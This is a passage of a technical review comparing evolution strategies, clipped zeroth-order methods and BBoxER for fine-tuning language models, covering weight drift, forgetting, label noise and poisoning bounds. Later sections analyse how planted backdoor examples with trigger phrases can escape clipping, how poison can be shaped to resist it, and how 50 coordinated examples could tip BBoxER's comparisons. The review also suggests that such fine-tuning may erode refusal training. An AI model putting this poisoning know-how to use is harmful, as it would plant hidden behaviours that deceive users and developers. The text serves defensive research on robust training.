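ES can move a model's weights much further than GRPO does, even though the smoothing argument can make it sound conservative. It also seemed conservative in the conciseness experiment of Qiu and colleagues, where it usually changed the model's answers less than GRPO did. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, trained a 4-billion-weight Qwen model on four tasks in turn and measured its distance from the original model in weight space. ES had moved it 87 units after the first task and 173 after the fourth, compared with 1.0 and 1.8 for GRPO. ES also changed more of the weights. About 88% of them moved by less than 0.00001 under GRPO, but only 2 to 4% did under ES.

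Most of this movement is random. The task depends on relatively few directions in weight space, and along the others a copy's noise has almost no effect on its score. ES still adds up that noise, so each step moves the model along each irrelevant direction by a random amount, with a standard deviation of α/√N for a learning rate α and N copies. Over T steps and d weights, the expected squared distance is

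α² · T · d / N

With the settings of Hoy and colleagues (α = 0.00075, N = 30, 100 steps per task), this gives distances of 87 and 173, almost exactly what they measured. GRPO's updates shrink when there is little left to learn, but under z-scored ES the weights keep drifting.

Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, confirmed in another way that most of the movement does little for the task. They undid every weight change of 0.0015 or less, 78% to 93% of all changes across four models, and performance on the training task stayed about the same.

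Weight changes that don't affect the training task may still affect other abilities. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* tracked a small Qwen model's score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible continuations, while training it on Countdown with evolution strategies. Countdown accuracy was close to its maximum after about 200 steps, but the HellaSwag score kept falling and ended roughly 10% below its best value. GRPO did not cause this decline. The study measured forgetting in only one model and on only one other task.

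Hoy and colleagues found a more mixed pattern. After training on all four tasks, ES lowered the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 77.5% to 73.8%, while GRPO raised it slightly. On an instruction-following test, ES improved the model's score by 2.2 points and GRPO lowered it by 1.3. ES changed the model's answers on Countdown less than GRPO did, as Qiu and colleagues would expect. But when training moved on to mathematics, ES shifted the model's answers to chemistry questions by a median KL divergence of 0.31, compared with 0.01 for GRPO.

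Schweighofer, Hayes and colleagues (2026), a group that includes Qiu, then looked for a remedy in *Overcoming Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning with Evolution Strategies* and found that the losses were often temporary. In one Countdown run, HellaSwag accuracy fell by 8 points over 300 steps and then recovered completely. GRPO also caused forgetting in some settings. The random-walk formula predicts less drift with more copies, and the results were consistent with this. The average change on six other tasks was −5.2 points with 30 copies, −0.6 with 128 and +0.3 with 256, although the 30-copy result varied a lot between runs.

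Large populations are expensive, so they propose anchored weight decay, which pulls the weights back towards their original values, w₀, after every step. One version is

w ← w − αλ(w − w₀)

where λ sets the strength of the pull. With 30 copies and a suitable λ, this reduced the average loss on the other tasks to 1.0 point and lowered the gain on Countdown only from 45.3 to 43.8 points. It added 1 to 2% to the running time.

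Ba and colleagues dispute that large drift necessarily causes forgetting. Their ES models' weights moved 41 to 44 times as far as their GRPO models' weights, yet the ES models mostly kept their performance on other tasks. They suspect that the earlier study's result reflects overfitting to its small training set. Schweighofer and colleagues also conclude that distance alone doesn't determine how much a model forgets. In their experiments, ES with anchoring still moved the weights more than ten times as far as GRPO but changed answers on other tasks by a similar amount.

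### Possible effects on earlier safety training

None of these forgetting studies measured whether ES fine-tuning weakens a model's earlier safety training. Schweighofer and colleagues leave this for future work. Cognizant's announcement of the method, *LLM Fine-Tuning Doesn't Have to Mean Forgetting* (2026), names safety as the next phase of the research. What follows is therefore inference.

Liu and colleagues found that random weight noise raised the original Llama model's rate of harmful answers from 8.3% to 22.3%. Much of the drift under ES is also random, and Hoy and colleagues found that moving a model along its ES update affected other tasks in much the same way as moving it in a random direction. ES favours weights that tolerate noise, but only for behaviour that the reward measures. If the reward counts solved puzzles, a copy that has stopped refusing harmful requests scores as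 well as one that still refuses. ES would therefore make a planted behaviour that earns reward more tolerant of noise without doing the same for the safety training.

With other training methods, this kind of damage can occur without harmful examples. *GradShield* (2026) cites extensive evidence that ordinary fine-tuning on harmless tasks reduces refusals. *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026) reports that refusal rates fell from 96–99% to about 70–75% over 500 steps of two "self-evolution" methods, which are not evolution strategies despite the name.

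Ba and colleagues' good results on other tasks are only partly reassuring. Some of their strongest evidence comes from tests that a model passes if at least one of its 32 answers is correct. Safety depends on every answer, because a model that refuses 31 times and complies once has still given a harmful answer.

Anchored weight decay might limit the damage by keeping the model closer to its safety-trained starting point. However, *RefusalGuard* (2026) found that ten harmful examples were enough to degrade the internal features behind refusal in a Llama model. It argues that general forgetting doesn't adequately explain such losses, so a remedy for forgetting, such as anchored weight decay, may not be enough.

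The decay is also unlikely to remove a planted behaviour, because it pulls each weight back in proportion to how far that weight has moved, regardless of which examples moved it. Countdown skill survived the decay because the reward kept reinforcing it, and a planted behaviour that keeps earning reward would probably survive too.

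## Mislabelled examples in zeroth-order fine-tuning

Smoothing helps against a bad example only if fitting that example requires unusually precise weights. Per-sample clipping is more direct because it limits how much each example can contribute, regardless of how hard the example is to fit. Gollapudi and colleagues used it to fine-tune language models on data with deliberately wrong labels. The ES studies don't include such a test.

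They used the two-point method, with one random direction u and a batch of 64 examples per step. Here aᵢ stands for the contribution of example i:

aᵢ = [fᵢ(w + λu) − fᵢ(w − λu)] / 2λ

Clipping replaces any contribution above a threshold c with c, and any below −c with −c, before averaging:

(1/|B|) · Σ Clip_c(aᵢ) · u

With c = 50, for example, contributions of 12, −30 and 672 become 12, −30 and 50.

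### From long gradients to equal votes

When λ is very small, aᵢ is the slope of the example's loss along u. Because u is random, this slope follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and a standard deviation equal to the length of the example's gradient, ‖∇fᵢ‖. Clipping therefore changes an example's contribution on most draws if its gradient is long, but only rarely if its gradient is short.

Gollapudi and colleagues prove that the average of the clipped estimate over all directions is

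(1/|B|) · Σ [2Φ(c/‖∇fᵢ‖) − 1] · ∇fᵢ

where Φ(x) is the probability that a number from the standard bell curve is below x. The part in square brackets is the weight of example i, and it equals the probability that the example's contribution lies between −c and c. In other words, an example's weight is its chance of escaping clipping.

The proof uses Stein's identity for Gaussian noise. If F is a function of the slope u·g, the average of F(u·g)·u is g times the average derivative of F. The clipping function has derivative 1 between −c and c and 0 elsewhere, so its average derivative is the probability that u·g lies between −c and c.

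The table shows the effect for c = 50.

| Length of the gradient | Weight | Pull (length × weight) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 10 |
| 50 | 0.68 | 34 |
| 100 | 0.38 | 38 |
| 500 | 0.08 | 40 |
| 5,000 | 0.008 | 40 |

The pull can't exceed c·√(2/π), or about 0.80c. This matches the cap that a bounded reward gives in ES, where the pull is at most 0.40 times the reward's range, because a clipped contribution has a range of 2c. Without clipping, the pull under cross-entropy has no such limit. If c is small compared with every gradient in the batch, all examples pull with about the same strength, and the update becomes an equal vote among them.

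The mislabelled SNLI example about the excavator fits the formula well. In that run, each of the 1,536 training examples came up about 417 times, and clipping reduced the excavator example's contribution 389 times, or 93% of the time. The formula predicts about 95% for contributions that average 672 in size.

### Training on wrong labels

Most experiments used RoBERTa, a language model with 355 million weights, on four classification tasks with at most 512 training examples per class. One task was repeated with OPT, which has 1.3 billion weights. Clipping helped even when the data had no added errors. On SNLI, average test accuracy over five runs was between 82.6% and 83.0% for thresholds from 5 to 100, compared with 80.9% without clipping.

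Part of this gain may come from larger steps. A step estimated along one random direction is unreliable. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) found in *Sparse MeZO* that a step estimated from 16 examples lowered the loss on those examples about 90% of the time, but on 16 others only about half the time. Unclipped training needs small steps because of this noise, and in their tests it diverged when the learning rate rose from 0.000001 to 0.000002. Clipping limits the damage from any one step. In the SNLI runs, the best learning rate was ten times higher with clipping (0.00001 with c = 50) than without it (0.000001).

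Gollapudi and colleagues then gave wrong labels to randomly chosen SNLI training examples, varying the share from 0 to 90%. With 30% mislabelled, the clipped model reached 73.7% test accuracy and the unclipped one 68.1%. The gap generally widened as they added errors, but it had disappeared by 50%. They also counted how often clipping affected each example. The count was clearly higher for mislabelled examples when 10% or 30% of labels were wrong, but similar for both groups when 70% were wrong.

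They suggest that the true labels become ambiguous at 50%. This is puzzling because SNLI has three labels, so if the errors are evenly spread, the correct label is still twice as common as either wrong one. A better explanation may be that clipping gives examples equal votes. In *Sign Operator for Coping with Heavy-Tailed Noise*, Kornilov, Zmushko and colleagues (2025) study an extreme form of clipping that keeps only the sign of each contribution. They point out that a majority vote improves with more voters only if each voter is right more than half the time. Maini and colleagues found that correct and mislabelled examples pull the model in nearly opposite directions, so equal votes from two groups of the same size would roughly cancel. Without clipping, a model can still learn that one label is more common than the others.

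Another experiment separates the effect of the bad examples from that of the larger steps. With 10% of the labels wrong, Gollapudi and colleagues divided the training data into mislabelled examples (about 10%), correctly labelled examples that clipping had affected more than 375 times (about 15%) and the rest. They trained new models on different combinations of these three groups. The table gives test accuracy.

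| Training data | Unclipped | Clipped, c = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Easy examples only | 81.5% | 81.1% |
| Easy and hard | 80.4% | 81.3% |
| Easy and mislabelled | 78.3% | 79.1% |
| All three groups | 77.6% | 79.4% |

Clipping makes no real difference on the easy examples, even with its higher learning rate. It helps only when the data include hard or mislabelled examples, which is good evidence that it works by reducing their weight. But wrong labels still lower the clipped model's score by about two points. Some of the differences are also small, and the spread of the five unclipped runs suggests that a single run can easily be off by 0.8 points.

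Training an unclipped model, discarding the 10% of examples with the highest loss as suspicious, and training again from the start also improved accuracy. Clipping did slightly better and needed only one round of training.

First-order training was still more accurate on the original SNLI labels, reaching 87.8% without clipping and 88.2% with it, compared with 80.7% and 83.2% for the zeroth-order method. The label-noise experiment has no first-order runs, so it doesn't show whether a developer with 30% wrong labels and enough memory for backpropagation would do better with clipped zeroth-order training.

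### Clipping before or after averaging

Many training programs clip the average of a batch instead of each example's contribution, which is too late to deal with an outlier. If 63 examples each contribute 1 and a mislabelled one contributes −100, the average is about −0.58, so the outlier has already reversed the sign of the average before clipping.

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Plain average | −0.58 |
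| Average, then clip at 0.5 | −0.50 |
| Clip each example at 1, then average | 0.97 |
| Winsorised mean, one example at each end | 1.00 |

The mislabelled example reverses the direction of the step, and clipping the average only makes the wrong step slightly shorter. The Winsorised mean sorts the contributions and replaces the k lowest with the next lowest and the k highest with the next highest. (Federated systems can apply a related rule, the trimmed mean, to whole participants.)

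On SNLI, clipping the average gave 81.1% at best, about the same as no clipping. *Stochastic Zeroth-Order Optimization Under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) found a similar weakness on an artificial problem with 100 dimensions and occasional extreme noise. Clipping the final update made training stable, but the error levelled off above the target.

More surprisingly, the Winsorised mean also reached only 81.1%, even though it limits examples before averaging and gives the best result in the invented batch. This is probably because it changes only a set number of extreme contributions and takes its limits from the batch itself, so the limits are large when many contributions are large. Per-sample clipping with a threshold of 5 or less changed far more contributions, at least 60 of the 64 at the start of training. So the limit has to act on each example before averaging, and apparently it also has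 to be fixed and low enough to give most examples nearly equal influence.

ES could in principle use the same method, because the formula for the weights is an average over random directions and holds for 30 directions as well as for one. But ES usually averages the rewards within each copy of the model before comparing copies, and clipping those averages would again be too late. A developer would have to keep a separate score for every example in every copy, clip the differences between copies for each example, and then average. This would take little memory, since each score is a single number, but Gollapudi and colleagues didn't test it.

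### Overconfidence and neglected hard cases

The clipped models are more accurate but overconfident. Calibration error measures the gap between confidence and accuracy. If a model is 95% confident in each of 100 answers and gets 83 right, the gap for those answers is 0.12. On SNLI, the average gap was 0.02 without clipping, 0.11 with c = 50 and 0.14 with c = 10.

Ambiguous examples normally limit a model's confidence, because cross-entropy gives a large loss to a confident wrong answer. Clipping weakens that correction. In the experiment with three groups of data, removing the hard examples had a similar effect on the unclipped model, raising the share of its answers with more than 93% confidence from about 23% to over 53%. This matters if people use the model's confidence to decide which answers to check.

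On the mislabelled training examples, though, a large gap can be a good sign. With 30% of labels wrong, the gap was 0.62 for the clipped model and 0.34 for the unclipped one. The clipped model confidently gave answers that disagreed with the wrong labels, while the unclipped model had partly memorised those labels.

Clipping depends on the size of a contribution, whatever its cause, so it also weakens correct examples that the model finds difficult. One training example describes a few people "in a restaurant setting" and is labelled as implying that the diners are at a restaurant. Gollapudi and colleagues list it as mislabelled, but the label seems right. Clipping reduced this example's contribution 404 times, more often than it reduced the excavator example's. This did not harm overall accuracy on SNLI, but it could do harm in a dataset where a few unusual examples carry essential information,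 such as rare side effects in medical records or the only examples of requests that the model should refuse.

### Why planted examples may escape

None of these experiments includes a planted behaviour, so the case against relying on clipping to stop one is partly inference. Clipping reduces the influence of examples that are hard to fit, but a consistent trigger is easy to fit. In *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025), 20 to 50 poisoned examples were enough to make language models begin nearly every answer with "Sure" when the trigger was present. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a backdoor in which a short phrase makes the model agree with whatever answer the user suggests. The backdoor works on almost every triggered prompt, while the same models answer only about 88% of ordinary questions correctly. Once a model has learned the planted rule this well, the poisoned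 examples have small gradients, so clipping leaves them at full weight.

Poisoned examples probably have long gradients early in training, and clipping limits them. But other examples offset them less than they offset random label errors, because correct examples of similar sentences counteract a random error, while no clean example contains the trigger. Suppose that two examples in a batch of 64 contain the trigger, and that a random direction affects only the model's response to it. The clean examples contribute 0 and the planted ones −100 each. The average is −3.1 without clipping and −1.6 with c = 50, so an attacker can make up the difference by planting four examples instead of two. With the learning rates from the SNLI runs, the clipped step would be five times as long as the unclipped one. Planting the extra examples may not be very difficult, since *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require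 a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that success in fine-tuning depends mainly on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the data.

First-order experiments give similar results. In *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020) attacked a simple classifier with training examples designed to make it misclassify one chosen target. With a single poisoned example, clipping cut the attack's success rate from 46.6% to 9.3%. When the attacker could add several, the attack succeeded at least 94% of the time at every clipping threshold they reported, although clipping raised the average number of poisoned examples needed from 1.1 to 5.4.

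Attackers can also design poison to withstand clipping. *HaS-Nets* (2020) describes poisoned images with softened labels, which seem to produce smaller gradients. Attacks using these images succeeded 63% of the time against clipping with a little added noise, compared with 10 to 20% for ordinary backdoors, although ordinary backdoors did better on another type of network. *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2020) proposes placing the poison along the direction in which the clean data vary least, where clean examples probably do little to counteract it.

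### Adding noise for a guarantee

Clipping combined with random noise can give a mathematical guarantee that covers planted examples as well as accidental ones. The guarantee comes from differential privacy, which was developed to stop a trained model from revealing whether any one person's record was in its training data. A training method has privacy level ε if changing one example changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε. An attacker who changes k examples can therefore change it by at most a factor of

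e^(kε)

*Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (Ma, Zhu and Hsu, 2019) shows that when a learner is differentially private, an attacker who can poison only a limited number of examples can reduce their expected loss, which measures how far they are from their goal, by at most a bounded factor.

The protection weakens quickly as k grows. Suppose training on clean data has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a model with a harmful behaviour. With ε = 1, three poisoned examples can raise that chance by a factor of at most about 20, to 1 in 50,000, and ten can raise it by a factor of at most about 22,000, to 2.2%. With 14 or more, the limit is above 100%, so it gives no protection.

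Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *DPZero*, designed a private zeroth-order method for language models. It clips each example's contribution, averages the results and adds one random number, z, before multiplying by u:

w ← w − η · [(1/n) · Σ Clip_c(aᵢ) + z] · u

Here n is the number of training examples. The direction u reveals nothing about the data, so only the single number in the brackets needs noise. The standard deviation of z is

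4c · √(2T · log(e + ε/δ)) / (nε)

where T is the number of steps and δ is a small allowance for failure. The noise grows with √T, so it doesn't average out over a long run as the sampling noise of a small ES population does. For 1,536 examples, 10,000 steps, ε = 2 and δ = 0.00001, it is about 0.64c, while the average it hides can't exceed c.

Clipping is especially convenient in zeroth-order fine-tuning because the method already calculates one number per example. First-order methods need a separate gradient for each example, which takes extra time and memory. On RoBERTa, DPZero took 0.347 seconds per step and the version without privacy took 0.345, with the same memory use. Adding privacy lowered accuracy on SNLI from 80.4% to 77.8% at ε = 6 and to 73.6% at ε = 2. On an easier sentiment task, accuracy fell only from 92.5% to 91.8% at ε = 2.

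The allowance δ weakens the protection against poisoning. With k changed examples, it can add at most δ · (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1) to the probability of an outcome. For ε = 1, δ = 0.00001 and ten poisoned examples, that is about 13 percentage points on top of the 2.2%. Protecting against larger attacks requires far more noise. To keep the factor at 20 for 50 poisoned examples, ε would have to be 0.06. The formula then gives noise of about 18c, and the model would probably learn very little.

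Defences of this kind often do better in practice than the guarantee implies. Ma and colleagues found that their attacks fell well short of the theoretical limit. Razmi, Lou and Xiong (2023), in *Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?*, tested first-order private training on image classifiers. At ε = 1, a backdoor failed completely when it was present in at most 10% of the training images of one class, although accuracy dropped by about 10%. In CIFAR-10, one of their two datasets, 10% of a class is 500 images, far too many for the guarantee to give a useful bound. The attack succeeded more often with more poisoned images, and the results also depended on the clipping threshold, the learning rate and other settings.

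Zhang and colleagues measured DPZero's accuracy but not its resistance to poisoning, and there seems to be no published test of a private zeroth-order method against planted examples. The CIFAR-10 results may not apply to language models, because Razmi and colleagues trained only the final part of their network, whereas DPZero can change every weight.

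## Fine-tuning from comparisons alone: BBoxER and its poisoning bound

Per-sample clipping with a low threshold gives every example in a batch nearly equal influence on an update. BBoxER (Black-Box Evolutionary Retrofitting) discards even more information, using only the result of comparing two versions of a model on the whole training set. If the comparison counts correct answers, a mislabelled example adds at most one to either version's count, however large its gradient. Labiad, Videau and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Tuning without Peeking* as an extra step for models that have finished their other training, and proved an upper bound on the probability that poisoned data change the result.

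### One comparison at a time

BBoxER can use many search algorithms. The simplest, OneFifth, repeats the following loop b times.

1. Take the best modification found so far and add random noise of scale σ to it.
2. Apply the new modification to the original model.
3. Compare the new model with the best model so far on the training set.
4. Keep only the outcome: better or not better.
5. If the new model is better, make it the best so far and double σ. Otherwise divide σ by 2^(1/4), which is about 1.19.

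Four failures cancel one success, so σ stays level when one attempt in five succeeds.

A modification is a list of numbers, usually far shorter than the list of the model's weights. In one experiment, it had 266,240 numbers, one for each weight in the normalisation layers of a Llama model with 8 billion weights. The method multiplied each of these weights by e^(0.01z), where z is the number listed for that weight, so z = 1 raises the weight by about 1%. The population is the series of modified copies that the search tries. As in ES, the copies differ only by random noise and share the same training data, but BBoxER only compares copies, while ES also uses the size of each copy's reward.

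Counting votes limits how much an outlier can affect a comparison between models. Labiad and colleagues counted the problems each model answered correctly, so each problem could change the margin between two models by only one correct answer. Votes can also come from people, as in A/B testing, where users compare two versions of a product. Keeping only the outcome of a comparison does not in itself limit an outlier's influence, and neither does ranking the copies in ES. If models are compared by total log-probability, one mislabelled example can still decide which one scores higher.

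### Gains on mathematics problems

Most experiments used GSM8K, which has 7,473 school mathematics problems for training and 1,319 for testing. The table gives accuracy after changes to the normalisation layers, averaged over five runs. The search algorithm was D-CMA, which tries models in groups and learns how much noise to add to each number it adjusts. HellaSwag, the test of choosing plausible continuations, shows whether the changes harmed an unrelated ability.

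| Model | GSM8K before | After 150 trial models | After 300 | HellaSwag before | HellaSwag after 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.0% | 55.2% | 56.7% | 80.7% | 80.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 77.3% | 77.8% | 78.6% | 79.9% | 79.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct | 80.0% | 82.9% | 83.6% | 74.9% | 75.0% |

The models improved modestly. Qwen solved about 47 more test problems. The first Llama model's gain after 150 trials was smaller than the variation between runs.

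Changing other parts of the model sometimes helped more. In a single run that modified all the attention layers and tried 300 models, the basic Llama model gained 7.1 points on GSM8K. It also gained 5.0 points on GSM+, which contains trickier versions of the same questions, but lost 0.9 on SVAMP, a set of simpler problems. Some of the improvement therefore carried over to related problems not used in the search. BBoxER did less well on ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice test on which the basic Llama model scores only about 55%. Training on it for 1,200 trials raised accuracy by about a quarter of a point. Labiad and colleagues suspect that small random changes can't do much for a model that is already weak at a task.

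Labiad and colleagues list robustness to poisoning among BBoxER's main strengths. They support this claim with a theorem, but none of their experiments used corrupted data.

### How close votes lead to a bound

The theorem describes a simplified version of BBoxER. In each of b comparisons, s examples or users vote for one of two models, and the majority wins. An attacker can alter up to m votes in every comparison. The probability that the attack changes the final model is then at most

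b · (2m + 1) / √(2πs)

A changed model here means any model other than the one that the same search would have reached with clean votes.

Altering m votes can reverse a majority only if the count is within m votes of a tie, and at most 2m + 1 counts are that close. These counts are most likely when the models are evenly matched and every vote is in effect a coin toss. According to the proof, any particular count then has a probability of at most 1/√(2πs), so the probability that a single comparison is close enough to reverse is at most (2m + 1)/√(2πs).

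The final model can change only if at least one of the b comparisons changes. By the union bound, the probability that at least one changes is at most the sum of their separate probabilities of changing. Multiplying the bound for a single comparison by b therefore gives the theorem.

One step of this proof is wrong by a factor of two. If two people vote by tossing coins, they split one each with a probability of 0.5, but the formula allows at most 0.28. The correct limit for a single count is √(2/(πs)), so the bound should be

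b · (2m + 1) · √(2/(πs))

The table applies both versions to several cases, starting with the size of the GSM8K experiments. Labiad and colleagues discuss only how the bound grows and shrinks, so these calculations are not theirs.

| Votes per comparison (s) | Comparisons (b) | Altered votes (m) | Published bound | Corrected bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7,473 | 150 | 1 | 2.1 | 4.2 |
| 7,473 | 72 | 1 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
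| 7,473 | 36 | 1 | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| 3.2 million | 150 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 12.9 million | 150 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 1 billion | 150 | 1 | 0.006 | 0.011 |
| 1 billion | 150 | 100 | 0.38 | 0.76 |

No probability can exceed 1, so a bound of 2.1 or 4.2 gives no information. With 7,473 training problems, the published bound drops below 1 only for 72 or fewer comparisons, and the corrected bound only for 36 or fewer. To get a bound of 10% for a single altered example over 150 comparisons, a developer would need about 3.2 million examples by the published formula and 12.9 million by the corrected one.

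Labiad and colleagues conclude that the method resists poisoning as long as m is well below √s/b. In the GSM8K setting, √s/b is 0.58, less than a single example. They also suggest using BBoxER with feedback from billions of users, a scale at which the bound is much more meaningful. But even with a billion votes per comparison, the bound allows an attacker with a hundred fake accounts up to a 76% chance of changing the result.

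### Where the theorem departs from practice

The theorem assumes that the votes in each comparison are independent. This is reasonable if new users vote each time. In the experiments, however, every comparison used the same 7,473 problems, and the early results determined which models the search tried later. The models in later comparisons therefore depended partly on the problems used to compare them, and the proof doesn't account for this dependence.

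It also assumes that every example affects which of two models is more accurate. A problem that both models solve, or both fail, has no effect. If the models disagree on a tenth of the problems, only about 747 problems affect the comparison, which makes the bound about three times as large.

Many of the experiments also fall outside the theorem because they used D-CMA, which ranks a group of candidates. The usual group size for this algorithm is 4 + 3·ln(d), rounded down, where d is the length of the modification. For the Llama experiment, that gives 41 candidates. One vote could matter in many more places in a ranking of 41 models than in a comparison of two.

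However, the theorem assumes a stronger attacker than most developers will face. This attacker has unlimited computing power, knows everything about the system and can choose different votes to alter in every comparison. Someone who plants examples in a fixed dataset has to choose them in advance and can't change them during training.

### A weak guarantee and an actual attack

A bound above 1 doesn't show that BBoxER is easy to poison, because the bound assumes the worst case, in which the models in every comparison are evenly matched. Suppose instead that the better model wins each of the 7,473 votes with probability 52%. Its average count is then about 149 votes above a tie, with a standard deviation of about 43, and a count within one vote of a tie would occur in at most 7 of every 100,000 comparisons. The chance of this happening at least once in 150 comparisons is at most about 1%,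 so one altered vote would rarely change a result.

If the models in every comparison really were evenly matched, the bound would be fairly close to the true value. Assuming the comparisons were also independent, an attacker who could change any one vote in each would be able to reverse at least one of the 150 results about 94% of the time. Most of the uncertainty is therefore about how evenly matched the models are, and Labiad and colleagues don't report the margins.

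Changing the final model is also much easier than making it do what the attacker wants. One reversed comparison might lead the search to a different random modification with the same accuracy and no harmful behaviour. This counts as a failure under the theorem, although the attacker has gained nothing.

Planted examples that work together are a more serious threat. Suppose an attacker adds 50 problems that share a trigger phrase and a planted answer. A new model gives that answer to all 50, and the current best model gives it to none. The two are equally good on clean problems but disagree on 747 of them, so the difference between their clean scores varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 27 problems. The planted examples put the new model 50 problems ahead, which raises its chance of winning from 50% to about 97%.

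These 50 examples make up less than 1% of the data, and each has only one vote. They decide the comparison because their votes all go to the same model, while the clean votes nearly cancel. The comparison discards the margin, so a lead of one problem counts as much as a lead of a thousand. Ranking in ES has the same weakness, because a small planted advantage can decide the order of otherwise tied copies. The clean data would still decide the comparison if the poisoned model were clearly worse at mathematics, but targeted attackers try to avoid that.

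### What 150 bits can hold

The strongest argument for BBoxER is that it limits how much information can pass from the training data to the model. If the starting model, search algorithm and random seed are fixed, the outcomes of the comparisons determine the final model. Each two-way comparison supplies at most one bit, so b comparisons can produce at most 2^b different final models, however many weights the search can change. Algorithms that use a detailed ranking can receive somewhat more than one bit per model compared.

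For a model with 8 billion weights stored at 16 bits each, one gradient takes up 128 billion bits. By contrast, BBoxER with b = 150 receives no more information from the data than 19 characters of plain text can hold at eight bits each.

This rules out large-scale memorisation. Labiad and colleagues estimate that *War and Peace* contains more than 20 million bits, and no procedure could recover it from 150 comparisons. Formally, they consider n different versions of a dataset. If n is greater than 2^b, at least two versions must produce the same final model, so nobody can always tell from the model which version the developer used. BBoxER never takes a gradient step, so it also blocks an attack that tampers with a pretrained model to make a single gradient step store a training example in its weights.

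The limit should also help with accidental errors, because a model trained this way can't memorise hundreds of unrelated wrong answers. Identifying one of 7,473 problems takes about 13 bits, so 150 bits could single out only about a dozen as exceptions, even if the model learned nothing else.

The same counting gives a guarantee against overfitting. For a model chosen without looking at the data, Hoeffding's inequality says that its accuracy on s random examples differs from its true accuracy by ε or more with a probability of at most 2e^(−2sε²). Since BBoxER can end with at most 2^b models, the corresponding limit for its final model is

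2 · 2^b · e^(−2sε²)

With 150 comparisons and 7,473 problems, the gap between training accuracy and accuracy on new problems of the same kind has at least a 95% chance of being under 8.5 percentage points. Unlike the poisoning bound, this bound is informative at the scale of the experiments.

Neither limit offers much protection against a backdoor, because a backdoor needs very little information. Specifying whether a model has one particular backdoor takes one bit, and choosing one of a thousand trigger phrases takes about ten more. The overfitting guarantee doesn't help either, since learning 50 planted answers changes training accuracy by less than one percentage point, well within the 8.5 points the guarantee allows.

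Under the bit limit, the attacker can only use the training data to select from the set of models that the search could reach, which the random seed fixes. If one in a million of these models had the planted behaviour, about 20 of the 150 available bits would in principle be enough to select one. In practice, the attacker would also have to influence the right comparisons, and it is hard to say how often suitable models would come up.

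### Traces of individual examples

Membership inference attacks give some indirect evidence about the influence of single examples. The attacker tries to work out whether a particular example was in a model's training data, usually by checking whether the model's loss on it is suspiciously low. Labiad and colleagues found that BBoxER models resisted these attacks, while equally useful fine-tuned models did not. This makes sense, because an attack based on loss will have trouble identifying training examples if training barely changes the loss on each one. The researchers measured that change directly, averaging its absolute value over the examples so that rises and falls wouldn't cancel.

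This is good evidence that BBoxER doesn't memorise individual problems, but poisoning can succeed without it. A backdoor depends on what the planted examples have in common. A model that has learned the general rule "give this answer when the trigger appears" will have a low loss on every triggered input, including those outside the training set. An attacker would then struggle to tell which triggered inputs were in the training set, even though the backdoor works perfectly.

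The formal privacy guarantee has a similar gap. In A/B testing, BBoxER uses only the users' votes, so changing the text of a prompt or an answer without changing the vote has no effect on the final model. Labiad and colleagues call this perfect differential privacy for the text, but it does not protect against dishonest votes. When BBoxER calculates each vote from a training example, they get a privacy guarantee with ε = 0 and δ = 3b/√(2πs), which is the poisoning bound for one altered vote. In the GSM8K setting, δ is again 2.1, although it is supposed to be a very small probability of failure. They acknowledge that a δ of this kind is insufficient for differential privacy.

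### Searching with unreliable comparisons

Researchers have long studied evolutionary search in which comparisons are sometimes wrong. In *Evolutionary Algorithms Are Significantly More Robust to Noise When They Ignore It*, Antipov and Doerr (2025) studied a simple algorithm that, like OneFifth, keeps one solution and replaces it when a mutated version scores at least as well. The task was to turn a random string of n zeros and ones into all ones, and the score was the number of ones before the first zero. Each time a string was scored, with probability q the algorithm instead received the score of that string with one random bit flipped.

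The usual advice is to score the current solution again at every comparison, so that one lucky error can't mislead the search for long. On this task, that advice turned out to be harmful. With re-scoring, the search is efficient only if q is at most of the order of log(n)/n², or roughly 1 in 2,000 for a string of 100 bits. If the algorithm keeps the first score, Antipov and Doerr prove that the average number of steps is at most

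(1 + q)n²/(1 − q)² + 3q/(2(1 − q))

For 100 bits, this is 10,000 steps without noise and about 60,000 when noise affects half of all scores, so the search is slower but still works.

An algorithm that keeps a wrong score can recover from it. If noise made a string look better than it was, the noise hid a zero in the string. A later mutation can turn that zero into a one, and the true score then matches the recorded one. If the algorithm instead re-scores a good solution, each new evaluation can make the solution look bad by chance, and the algorithm may replace it with a worse one.

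It is unclear how far this applies to language models. The task is unusually sensitive to noise, since one flipped bit near the start removes almost the whole score. A/B testing with BBoxER resembles the re-scoring version, because users have to judge the current best model again in each comparison. On a fixed dataset, re-scoring makes no difference if a model always gives the same answers, because its score stays the same, including the contribution from any planted examples.

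Wang and Lu (2026), in *Depth over Fidelity in Fixed-Budget Noisy Evolution Strategies*, examined algorithms that rank a group of candidates, including the family to which D-CMA belongs. If random noise affects each score, repeating the evaluation k times and averaging makes it less likely that two candidates end up in the wrong order. The number of repeats needed for a given reliability is proportional to

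1/Δ²

where Δ is the true difference between the candidates. Half the difference therefore requires four times as many repeats. As the search settles on a small region, the candidates become more alike and the differences shrink, so reliable rankings cost more and more. This is also when a group of planted examples would most easily tip a comparison.

Scoring a candidate repeatedly uses evaluations that could go toward further search. With 3,000 evaluations and ten candidates per step, a developer can make 300 updates by scoring each candidate once, but only 60 by scoring each five times. Wang and Lu recommend making more updates when rankings are unreliable. Their method estimates the probability that each candidate holds each rank, then averages the weights for those ranks according to their probabilities. A candidate with a 60% chance of belonging to the best group gets 60% of the weight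 it would get if its membership were certain. This improved results when noise was high and evaluations were limited.

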